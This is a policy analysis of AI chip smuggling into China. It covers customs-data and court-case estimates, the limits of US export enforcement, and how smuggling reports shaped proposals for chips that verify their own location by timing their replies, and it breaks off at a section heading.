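Customs records offer a check that does not depend on sellers' claims or guesses about detection. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares records from both ends of one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Malaysian exporters had reason to hide the goods, but Chinese importers had little, since US export controls do not bind them under Chinese law. At $250,000 to $400,000 per eight-chip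 server, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 64,000 to 102,000 chips. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit that only one country counts, and some of the servers may not have held AI chips. Still, the gap makes it hard to believe that only a few thousand chips were smuggled.

### Compared with legal sales and Chinese production

The $510 million in allegedly diverted servers looks larger next to lawful trade when measured by computing power than by number of chips. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, according to a Reuters report that Grunewald and Fist cite, so 7,000 to 16,000 chips would be less than 2% of that year's H20 shipments. But the H20 is much weaker than the diverted chips, and Epoch puts all the H20s that China imported before the April 2025 restriction at about 220,000 H100-equivalents. If the diverted servers had the average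 mix of chips that Epoch assumes for the whole Super Micro scheme, they held 13,000 to 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% to 13% of the H20 total. The servers allegedly moved in about three weeks, while the H20 imports took over a year.

Chinese output is harder to estimate. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, says that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, so the servers in the $510 million would equal roughly 4% to 8% of its annual count. Their share would be larger measured by computing power, since Grunewald and Fist rate the best banned chip at two to three times the performance of the best Chinese one. Grunewald and Fist also report that TSMC had made enough components for Huawei to assemble between 750,000 and 1.1 million of its Ascend 910C chips. Counting those chips makes smuggling look much less important in 2024.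 Grunewald and Fist estimate that it supplied 1% to 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

Chinese companies held 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch figure quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* that leaves out smuggled and offshore chips. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled through 2025 would make smuggled hardware 36% of the combined stock. The share would be 20% with the low estimate and 58% with the high one. A policymaker could reasonably conclude from 20% that export controls are working despite some smuggling, and from 58% that they have failed. The evidence doesn't rule out either share.

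### Where the numbers can go wrong

Adding the headline figures together could count some servers twice. Financial Times reporters found Super Micro machines for sale on the Chinese black market in the same months that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants were sending servers there. Epoch's analysts could not tell how far the two overlap, so the $1 billion and $510 million figures may partly cover the same goods. They did not add their export-side and Chinese-side totals either, because a chip that left Malaysia and turned up in Shenzhen could be counted in both.

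The estimates are also partly based on one another. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by starting from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch also took its ranges for vendor numbers in 2024 and for typical sales from CNAS. The three results are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

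Brokers have reason to exaggerate how many H100s they can supply, because large claims attract customers, and several brokers can advertise the same stock. Grunewald and Fist accept that some of the listings they found were probably fake or offered counterfeits. Online listings can also lead to an undercount, because a buyer who wants thousands of chips is more likely to negotiate privately with a supplier further up the chain.

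The assumed detection rate has the largest effect on the export-side estimate. If investigators and reporters had exposed 100,000 diverted chips, that would imply a total of 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, or a million at 10%. Epoch chose its central figure of 25% partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is sensible but does not establish the rate for GPUs. Counting only documented chips gives a tiny total. C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million through Chinese institutions' purchases between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. It also found $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs routed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2022 to 2025.

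Chips that stay in a third country are the hardest to classify. Epoch's figure of 50,000 chips for Megaspeed is the difference between the 136,000 GPUs that Bloomberg found the company had imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips might be in Shanghai or in a warehouse that nobody visited, and Epoch's simulation includes the possibility that none reached China. A later report, relayed by Tom's Hardware, tied a former Megaspeed executive to the smuggling of about 240,000 GPUs. That is far more than Bloomberg found the company had imported by November 2025, so either she also worked through other firms or one of the figures is wrong.

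Evidence from computer networks may also fail to show where chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 B300 chips in the company's network but could not establish their physical location. Epoch's total covers only hardware that entered China, so it excludes lawful rentals abroad and diverted chips that stay in places like Johor.

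Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that smuggling and remote access together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the remote share at about a fifth in November 2026, but the newsletter had estimated more than a third in April using an earlier model.

### From "no evidence" to an admission

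In May 2025 Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. He has also argued that the servers were too big to smuggle. Nvidia responded to the Financial Times report that July by saying that building data centres from smuggled products was inefficient. It has also told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

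By October 2026 the company was instead arguing that diversion was small. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that it was "a drop in the bucket", at less than half of one percent "in recent court cases", and mentioned tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries. If the percentage refers to those GPUs, half of one percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, which is not far from CNAS's median estimate for 2024. The percentage also leaves out any diversion that never reached a court. Epoch's median estimate of diversion is about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

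Huang resigned on 12 November, after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its chips. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that he argued "no company alone can stop smuggling".

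Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying when he denied chip diversion in a May 2025 remark in Taiwan (opening statement in Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The dates leave some doubt about whether he lied. According to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, Huang testified that he first suspected diversion "around 2025", which could mean before or after the remark. He also said he had learned of the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the same month as the remark, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June.

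Huang still says that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. But he told senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia may have found no proof partly because its inspectors could not see everything.

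## Why licences, paperwork and inspections missed diverted chips

The argument for building controls into chips rests on the claim that ordinary enforcement cannot stop smuggling, which is only partly right. Transformer wrote in 2025 that BIS's limited resources had made a crackdown almost impossible, and a false buyer in Southeast Asia did face few obstacles before the chips shipped. But in the two largest cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, people doing ordinary compliance or enforcement work became suspicious well before the sales stopped.

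### Where a false buyer gets through

A seller applying for a licence has to explain the deal to an official before the goods ship. Until November 2026 most sales to Southeast Asia didn't need a licence, so a shell company posing as a Malaysian data centre could buy chips without any licensing officer reviewing the sale.

Applying for a licence would not have guaranteed a close look either. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, officials processed about 30,500 applications for all kinds of controlled goods in 2025, taking 62 days on average. In the fiscal year that ended that September, they made only 54 pre-licence checks, which are visits to a proposed buyer before shipment. That is roughly one check for every 565 applications, although the two periods differ by three months.

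Screening was therefore mostly the seller's job, and false buyers got through at this step. A seller can check the customer's name against government lists of restricted parties and ask who will use the goods, but a newly registered company has a clean record. Grunewald told Transformer that shell companies relabel the chips, send them on to China and disappear, so blacklisting one afterwards achieves little.

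BIS tried to make screening stricter on 13 May 2025 with guidance on preventing the diversion of AI chips. The guidance lists red flags in a customer's behaviour and checks for the seller to make, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Exporters should verify when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and what its data centre can handle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. A company formed just after the controls began may exist to get round them, and one without enough electricity or floor space for its servers probably plans to send them elsewhere.

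Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) notes that the red flags are illustrative and add to older "Know Your Customer" guidance. The new guidance is not binding, but sellers who skip the checks may face heavier penalties, according to another law firm, A&O Shearman.

The Super Micro case suggests that these were the right questions, since Company-1 allegedly needed false leases to hide its lack of space. Compliance staff held shipments, but insiders allegedly got the holds lifted. EconoTimes, citing the indictment, reports that one auditor was away during the August 2025 audit, three months after the guidance, and was staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Guidance on what to ask does little when someone senior at the seller wants the sale to go through.

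### What an end-use check can find

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. The total includes checks on all types of items the agency controls, and the annual report does not give a separate figure for AI chips.

BIS had very few of these officers. In September 2024 Matthew Axelrod, then its enforcement chief, put the number at about 11 and said the agency sometimes sent agents from the United States to make checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). Axios (2025) reported 12 the following June. With 11 or 12 officers, each would have made roughly 140 checks in the year, or nearly three a week.

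A check after shipment shows where the machines are on the day of the visit. The owner can move them the following week, and officers that busy will not return soon. The dummy servers exposed a different weakness, which BIS could reduce without changing the chips. The dummies didn't work, so an inspector who chose machines at random and had the operator switch them on would have had a good chance of finding one:

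chance of finding a dummy = 1 − (1 − share of dummies)^(machines tested)

If a fifth of the machines in a large hall are dummies, testing ten at random will find at least one about 89% of the time. Testing is harder in a warehouse, where someone has to unpack and connect each server first. But a buyer who claims to need the servers for its own data centre should have to explain why it has not installed them.

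### Prosecution and penalties

Prosecution usually begins after the chips are gone, so it mainly helps by deterring later schemes. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters (2026), told a House subcommittee that penalties under the Export Control Reform Act are too low. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher.

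Low maximum fines seem a weak explanation for the large chip cases. On a $120 million order the maximum would be $240 million, which would hurt any company that could pay it. The harder problem is collecting a fine from a shell company that no longer exists. The largest recent penalties in Peters's testimony fell on established firms, including $95 million for Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, and $252 million for Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Such fines give sellers a reason to screen customers properly but do little to deter a broker in Malaysia.

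BIS's conviction figures are also a poor guide to chip enforcement. Its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025, according to its annual report, but the cases at the top of the list involve heroin, firearms, stolen vehicles and aircraft parts for Venezuela. Even a case that looks strong can run into trouble in court, as when a court excluded key evidence in one of the five US prosecutions over Nvidia equipment that EconoTimes surveyed.

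### How many people BIS has

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

| Fiscal year | Funding for BIS enforcement | Enforcement positions | Enforcement officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $87 million | – | 11 or 12 export control officers |
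| 2026 | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

The 2025 funding figure comes from Peters and the later rows from Kessler. The apparent doubling of staff abroad between 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect a broader definition, because Kessler counted "enforcement officials" while the earlier figures covered export control officers. *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, cites a November 2026 report in The Atlantic that put the number of special agents overseas at about a dozen, out of fewer than 200 in all.

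Congress has offered less than the administration requested. For 2026, the White House wanted 123% more for enforcement, but figures from Peters and Kessler imply an increase of about 40%. For 2027, it requested $450 million for all of BIS, up from $235 million, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

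BIS has grown before without stopping chip smuggling, but we can infer little from that about what a larger budget aimed at chips would do. Its funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. More than half of that growth came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS used it mainly for controls on Russia and a new office for the information technology supply chain.

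### Suspicions that officials did not act on

Staff numbers don't fully explain the Megaspeed case. In the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce says it noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 BIS agents made an end-use check with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

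On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified US goods. RedState, citing The Atlantic, reports that one trade expert thought the listing's wording might still leave the company with access to many types of AI chips.

Former officials blame their superiors for failing to act on suspected smuggling. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, one says that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips and that directors took no action. Up to 50 skilled employees left over 18 months. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, a source says officials cut back 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips after repeated meetings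 with the company's executives. Investigators reportedly began sending cases to the FBI instead, and a former law enforcement official says the Super Micro case started as an export enforcement case.

These sources are anonymous, and some may hold grudges against the people they describe. A spokesman for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called claims that he interfered "completely false". But some public evidence points to inaction. The Federal Register shows no additions to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, the first gap of more than a year since 2008. In the department's defence, BIS reported 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 the year before, and says it co-led the Super Micro investigation.

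If the former officials are even partly right, the claim that ordinary enforcement could not stop chip diversion needs qualifying. In these cases enforcement produced leads, and the failure came later, in deciding whether to stop a sale or restrict a customer. A location report from a chip would probably go to the same agency and need a similar decision.

### Permits, hidden trackers and rewards for informers

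Governments have also tried controls that don't require changes to the chips. Malaysia's trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that anyone exporting high-performance US-made AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit and would have to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The rule gave Malaysian officials a legal reason to stop re-exports at their own ports, which US agents have no power to do.

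Malaysia's permit rule is weak because it relies on exporters to declare the goods. The gap in the 2024 and 2025 customs records suggests some exporters were already hiding servers. Most of that period came before the rule, and the totals cannot show whether the trade fell afterwards. BIS extended its own licence requirement to Malaysia 16 months after the rule was announced, which suggests it did not think the permit was enough.

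Reuters reported in August 2025 that US agents had also secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted to China. They attached some trackers to shipping boxes and hid others in the packaging or the servers. A tracker can show where a shipment went even if the end-user statement is false, but only if agents choose the shipment in advance and smugglers do not find the device. Reuters also described court papers in which one alleged smuggler told another to look for trackers. Reuters did not say how many shipments were tracked, so the method's success rate is unknown.

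The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report smuggling. The Senate passed it in May 2026, and it was pending in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Informants could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected if their original information led to a successful case. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting site within 120 days and open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also bar employers from retaliating against informants.

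Paying whistleblowers seems well suited to schemes like the one alleged at Super Micro, which needed brokers, warehouse workers and a logistics company to keep quiet. On a $95 million fine, the reward would be between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. But the reward depends on the government collecting the fine, and the House version described in PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* pays only when the amount collected exceeds $1 million. Someone who exposes a shell company with an empty bank account might therefore get nothing, while an employee who exposes a large server maker could receive millions. The House version allows people who are not US citizens to claim, which matters because much of the smuggling takes place abroad.

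### More inspectors, or a licence for every shipment

Many people in Washington would rather enlarge BIS than wait for new technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress for more field officers and better computer systems at the agency. A July 2025 House bill would have required at least 20 export control officers abroad, up from 11, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). At the 2025 pace, 65 officers could make about 9,000 checks a year.

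Inspections suit chips better than most controlled goods, because a customer buying thousands of GPUs needs a building, a large electricity supply and staff, all of which an inspector can look for. Most of the diversion on Epoch's list also comes from two cases. If that is typical, inspectors could cover much of the risk by visiting a modest number of large buyers, before delivery and unannounced afterwards. But large schemes are easier to discover, so the list may overstate their share, and small ones could continue among buyers that inspectors don't visit.

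If every shipment to a high-risk country needed a licence, an official could check buyers at the stage where false ones now get through. The official could ask for leases and ownership records, and refuse the sale if the answers looked wrong. BIS is now trying a version of this under its November 2026 rule, which is too new to have shown results. Honest buyers will have to wait for decisions, and applications will add work for an agency that has lost many of its chip specialists.

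A licence requirement would also miss exporters who never apply. Hsu's group shipped GPUs with papers that misdescribed the goods, and a smuggler willing to do that will not apply for a licence. More customs inspections might catch some of those shipments. BIS would still depend on repeat visits, informants or the buyer's own reports to learn that chips exported under a valid licence had later moved elsewhere.

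## How smuggling reports changed the argument for controls built into chips

If a chip could report its own location, BIS could learn of a later move without a visit or an informant. Many people in Washington say that smuggling created the demand for such chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, argues for example that diversion showed the limits of traditional export controls and that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in response.

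Researchers proposed building controls into AI chips before anyone had good evidence of large-scale smuggling, mainly so that governments could check compliance with limits on AI training. Smuggling reports later gave Congress a reason to take up one of these controls, the location check.

### Proposals that began with AI training

A hardware-enabled mechanism uses a chip's own hardware to help verify or enforce rules about the chip's location or use. Early proposals mostly dealt with use. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way for governments to find out whether anyone has trained an AI model in breach of agreed rules, such as a limit on total computation.

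In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the recorded training to see whether they produced the saved copies. A copy with no matching record would point to an undeclared run.

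The scheme also needed a register of who owned each chip, because a country could otherwise train models on a hidden stockpile. Smuggling would matter here, but Shavit modeled the scheme on nuclear arms control, in which international inspectors check that countries keep their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He even hoped that if the US and China could agree on permitted uses for controlled chips, and verify compliance, the US might be able to reverse some of its export restrictions.

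Shavit assumed that a chip owner might cheat but would want to keep looking compliant. That fits a government or a large AI company, but not a shell company, which can stop answering questions once the chips have left. A scheme for catching smugglers therefore has to deal with silence as well as false answers.

Smuggling played a larger part in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024). Tim Fist, one of its three authors, had co-written the think tank's first smuggling estimate a few months earlier. CNAS argued that smuggling was already happening and could grow a lot. It named export enforcement as a promising first use for on-chip controls, with checks on large training runs under international agreements to come later. It also worried that broad export controls were hurting American chip companies and encouraging foreign ones to do without US technology.

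CNAS proposed a security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where required, a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. A regulator could then refuse to renew the licences of smuggled chips, or of chips used by a developer that broke a rule on training. The second use was the one that reached the wider public. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, an article for Wired, presented the proposal mainly as protection against dangerous AI. Fist told him that a developer might need to pass a safety evaluation before deploying a model.

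RAND, a US research organisation, published a paper on hardware-enabled governance in the same month. The paper's full title refers to technical solutions to exempt chips otherwise covered by entries 3A090 and 4A090, so its stated aim was to make some lawful exports possible. A chip that enforced limits on its own use would also be worth less to a smuggler.

For the rest of 2024, papers continued to give different reasons for on-chip controls. Despite its title, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) has an abstract about preventing unregulated training of dangerous models. It proposes a firmware update that disables any chip without a current licence. In August, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) argued for on-chip controls in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* on the grounds that AI needs international governance. By December, however, CNAS (2024)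 put detecting and deterring smuggling first in its list of benefits.

Interest in funding this research also came partly from the wish to verify agreements. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for funding partly because countries will struggle to reach AI agreements they cannot check. Treaties remain a motive in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce.

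### What the first smuggling evidence led to

Evidence of smuggling was thin in 2023. In June, CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* drew on press reports that Chinese organisations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, were getting restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rental. One report put the number of restricted chips already in China at 40,000 to 50,000, but some of those could have arrived lawfully before October 2022. That autumn the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, concluded in *AI Chip Smuggling into China* that smuggling was happening on a limited scale.

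Fist and Erich Grunewald summarised and extended the IAPS research in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the source of the estimate of a few hundred chips for that year. They thought a determined effort could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips into China a year. They made four recommendations, none of which involved changing the chips: BIS should keep a register of exported chips and inspect a random sample, sellers should screen large buyers more carefully, Southeast Asian governments should make their own checks, and Congress should give BIS about $57 million more a year.

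Sampling is attractive because BIS would need to find only one missing chip to know that something was wrong. The number of inspections depends on the size of the stock and on how large a diversion BIS wants to detect:

inspections = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − smuggled chips ÷ total chips)

If a million chips had been exported, inspecting 229 at random would give a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of 10,000. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, a quarter of the number of end-use checks BIS made on all goods in fiscal 2025. Owners would send each selected chip to a nearby US office at short notice, and the programme would cost about $11 million a year. With ten million chips abroad, it would need about 5,000 inspections a year.

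This approach would have caused trouble for Company-1 in the Super Micro case, because a warehouse of dummies would not satisfy an official who asked for a particular chip by its identity number. The approach works only if BIS knows who is supposed to have each chip, and in 2023 it had no reliable way to know that.

In April 2024, *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024) still described the specifics of smuggling as opaque. Press investigations that summer filled in some of the details. New York Times reporters found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and The Information interviewed eight smugglers. A September briefing, *Chinese chip smuggling presents fresh US challenges* (2024), predicted that Washington would use political capital to persuade regional partners to enforce the controls.

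BIS responded by requiring more licences. It had already extended the requirement beyond China in 2023 because of diversion, and in January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule placed some form of restriction on exports to all but 18 countries. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that growing evidence of smuggling was partly responsible for this expansion. It recommends that BIS instead relax controls on chips with features that make misuse harder, and let companies work out how to build those features.

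By the end of 2024, the Biden administration had plenty of evidence of smuggling, but it chose broader licensing instead of on-chip controls. That evidence alone therefore can't explain why Congress took up location checks a few months later.

### DeepSeek, Foster and the AI Action Plan

The most likely candidate is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. In early 2025 it released an open model that could work through problems in steps, and said training had cost $5.6 million, far less than its American competitors spend. Claims Journal (2025) reported that technology shares fell and people in Washington began asking how the company had done it.

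On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and might have got them by evading export controls (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). The committee also said that only some of the chips DeepSeek used were subject to the controls, so the 60,000 cannot be a count of smuggled chips. It separately criticised Nvidia for designing a modified chip to get round the October 2023 thresholds, which was lawful and which a location check would not have prevented.

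PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reports that the committee's main recommendations were to expand export controls, enforce them better and prepare for strategic surprises from advanced AI. The committee also wanted end-use monitoring for advanced chips, according to The National CIO Review's *U.S. House Links DeepSeek to Chinese Military and Tech Misuse*. This monitoring could rely on chips that report their location or on more inspectors. The National CIO Review article describes the idea that DeepSeek bought chips through proxies or shell companies as speculation.

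Within ten days the committee was stating as fact, in its weekly newsletter *The Select* (2025), that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek and that the company had acquired them through shell companies and third-party vendors.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, explicitly cited smuggling as his reason for proposing on-chip controls. He told Reuters on 5 May 2025 that he would introduce a bill to verify where exported chips were and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He said there were credible reports of large-scale smuggling, some of them not public. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored in the House, would require the location check and leave further safeguards for the Commerce Department to study.

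DeepSeek probably did more to make chips a priority in Congress than to prove that smuggling was widespread. Its success could have supported an argument against chip controls, since withholding chips does little to hold back a company that needs very little computing power. The House Select Committee on the CCP's figure of 60,000 chips weakened that argument because it suggested that DeepSeek had depended on American hardware after all. The committee later said in a letter to the Commerce Department that Nvidia's own records showed Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve its R1 model dramatically, but this technical support would have been just as useful on chips that DeepSeek had bought lawfully.

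The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule is a weaker explanation. The Trump administration announced it on 13 May, the same day BIS issued its guidance on diversion and eight days after Foster had described his bill. The withdrawal may still have helped the bill, because the rule would have limited how many chips could go to much of the world, and without it more chips could reach Southeast Asia, where they would be harder to track. But in March 2026 John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, cited the Super Micro and Janford charges and the AI Action Plan as his reasons for supporting the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's account of a committee press release. The committee presented the bill as a response to its DeepSeek report.

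The White House published that plan in July 2025. It called on the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute", Transformer reported. This wording did not commit anyone to a mandate, but it let Republicans in Congress present the bill as the president's own policy, as Moolenaar did.

### The argument and its premises

The case for location checks, as its supporters had developed it by mid-2025, has four premises, and smuggling evidence supports them very unequally.

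| Premise | Support from smuggling evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Diversion of AI chips is large | Strong, although the total is uncertain |
| 2. Ordinary checks fail to stop it | Partial |
| 3. Chips can report where they are | None; this is an engineering question |
| 4. Reporting would deter diversion | Slight and indirect |

If all four are true, requiring chips to report their location would reduce smuggling. Whether the government should require it also depends on the costs and whether cheaper measures would work as well.

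Diversion is large even without counting researchers' guesses. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about a quarter of the computing power that China got from lawful imports and its own factories. Some other figures cited as evidence of large-scale diversion are less relevant. CSIS mentions more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips that reached China through grey markets, but Nvidia was lawfully shipping downgraded chips there in similar numbers. CSIS also mentions more than two million chips that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC through front companies, but a tracking function in Nvidia's products would not stop such orders.

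The premise that ordinary checks fail is harder to establish. The court cases show that false buyers got past sellers and inspectors, but they date from when BIS had about a dozen officers abroad and most shipments to Southeast Asia needed no licence. They cannot show that the agency would also fail with 65 officers, or with the register and random inspections that Fist and Grunewald recommended, because it has not tried either. Someone who thinks Congress will never pay for enough inspectors can reasonably accept the premise anyway, but smuggling evidence has little bearing on that judgement about Congress.

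Evidence that chips can report their location has to come from engineers. Transformer describes a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the mechanisms in policy proposals remained largely unexamined from an engineering perspective. CNAS warned in January 2024 that companies do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Smugglers have that access, sometimes for weeks. None of the US charges involves tampering with a chip, but those chips reported nothing, so the defendants had no reason to tamper with them.

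The reports deter smuggling only if people act on them, and a faster warning is of little use to an agency that took about two years to act on its suspicions of Megaspeed. Prices in China are also high enough for smugglers to pay for ways around a check. The highest reported asking price for a B300 server there is more than five times the US price, so paying a technician to defeat the location function might be a minor expense.

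The best reason to expect location checks to have some effect is that large smugglers buy repeatedly. Company-1 kept ordering from Super Micro for two years. If its first few hundred servers had stopped responding to location checks, or had responded from too far away, Super Micro could have refused the next order without waiting for an indictment, and its managers would have found it harder to explain away a compliance hold. A buyer who disappears after one shipment would lose nothing by being found out. The checks would therefore probably do more against schemes like Super Micro's than against small brokers, and those large schemes account for most of the chips on Epoch's list.

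Location reports might help honest buyers even if they didn't deter smugglers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that chip owners could use the reports as evidence that their chips had not gone to restricted buyers, which could reduce the cost of complying with the rules. This might make buying easier for a Malaysian data centre that now has to show a seller its leases and ownership records.

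### Looser sales to China

The case for controls built into chips depends on the US government wanting to keep advanced chips out of China. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification made sense only while that was true, and that this might soon change. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, saw the White House giving more weight to American companies' market share. The later decisions on the H20 and H200 partly supported their views.

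The case for tracking remains, though looser sales should weaken it because a company that can buy an H200 lawfully has less reason to pay a smuggler for one. The presumption of denial still applies to Blackwell chips, which Miller described as far better than anything China can make. The Chip Security Act also advanced, passing the House Foreign Affairs Committee about two months after BIS made H200 licences possible.

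The two policies may conflict less than they seem to. CNAS suggested in 2024 that the Commerce Department reward companies for building in security features by relaxing the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. Shavit had similarly hoped that verification would let chipmakers resume sales. A member of Congress could consistently want Nvidia to sell H200s to Alibaba and want to know that the chips stay there. But the administration did not make its H200 decision conditional on location checks, so it gave up some of the leverage that CNAS had wanted it to use.

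Licensed sales also mean that a reply from an H200 in China no longer proves that someone diverted the chip, so BIS would have to compare the reply with its licence records. The timing method that most supporters favour can rule out distant places but does not give an exact address, so it would miss an approved buyer that passed its chips to another firm in the same city.

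## How a chip's location can be checked by timing its replies

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message very quickly must be close to the sender. Delay-based location verification uses this limit to test an owner's claim about where a chip is. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer within a few thousandths of a second, the chip is in or near Singapore.

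IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in April 2024, argued for timing over two more familiar methods. A chip could use GPS to find its position, usually to within 3 to 100 metres, and report it. Or a regulator could locate the chip from its internet address or from nearby phone masts and wifi networks. Both methods can be more precise than timing. But satellite signals often don't reach the racks in a data centre, and civilian GPS isn't encrypted, so false signals are cheap to produce. In a test, University of Texas researchers used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Internet addresses are also easy to disguise.

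### One check from start to finish

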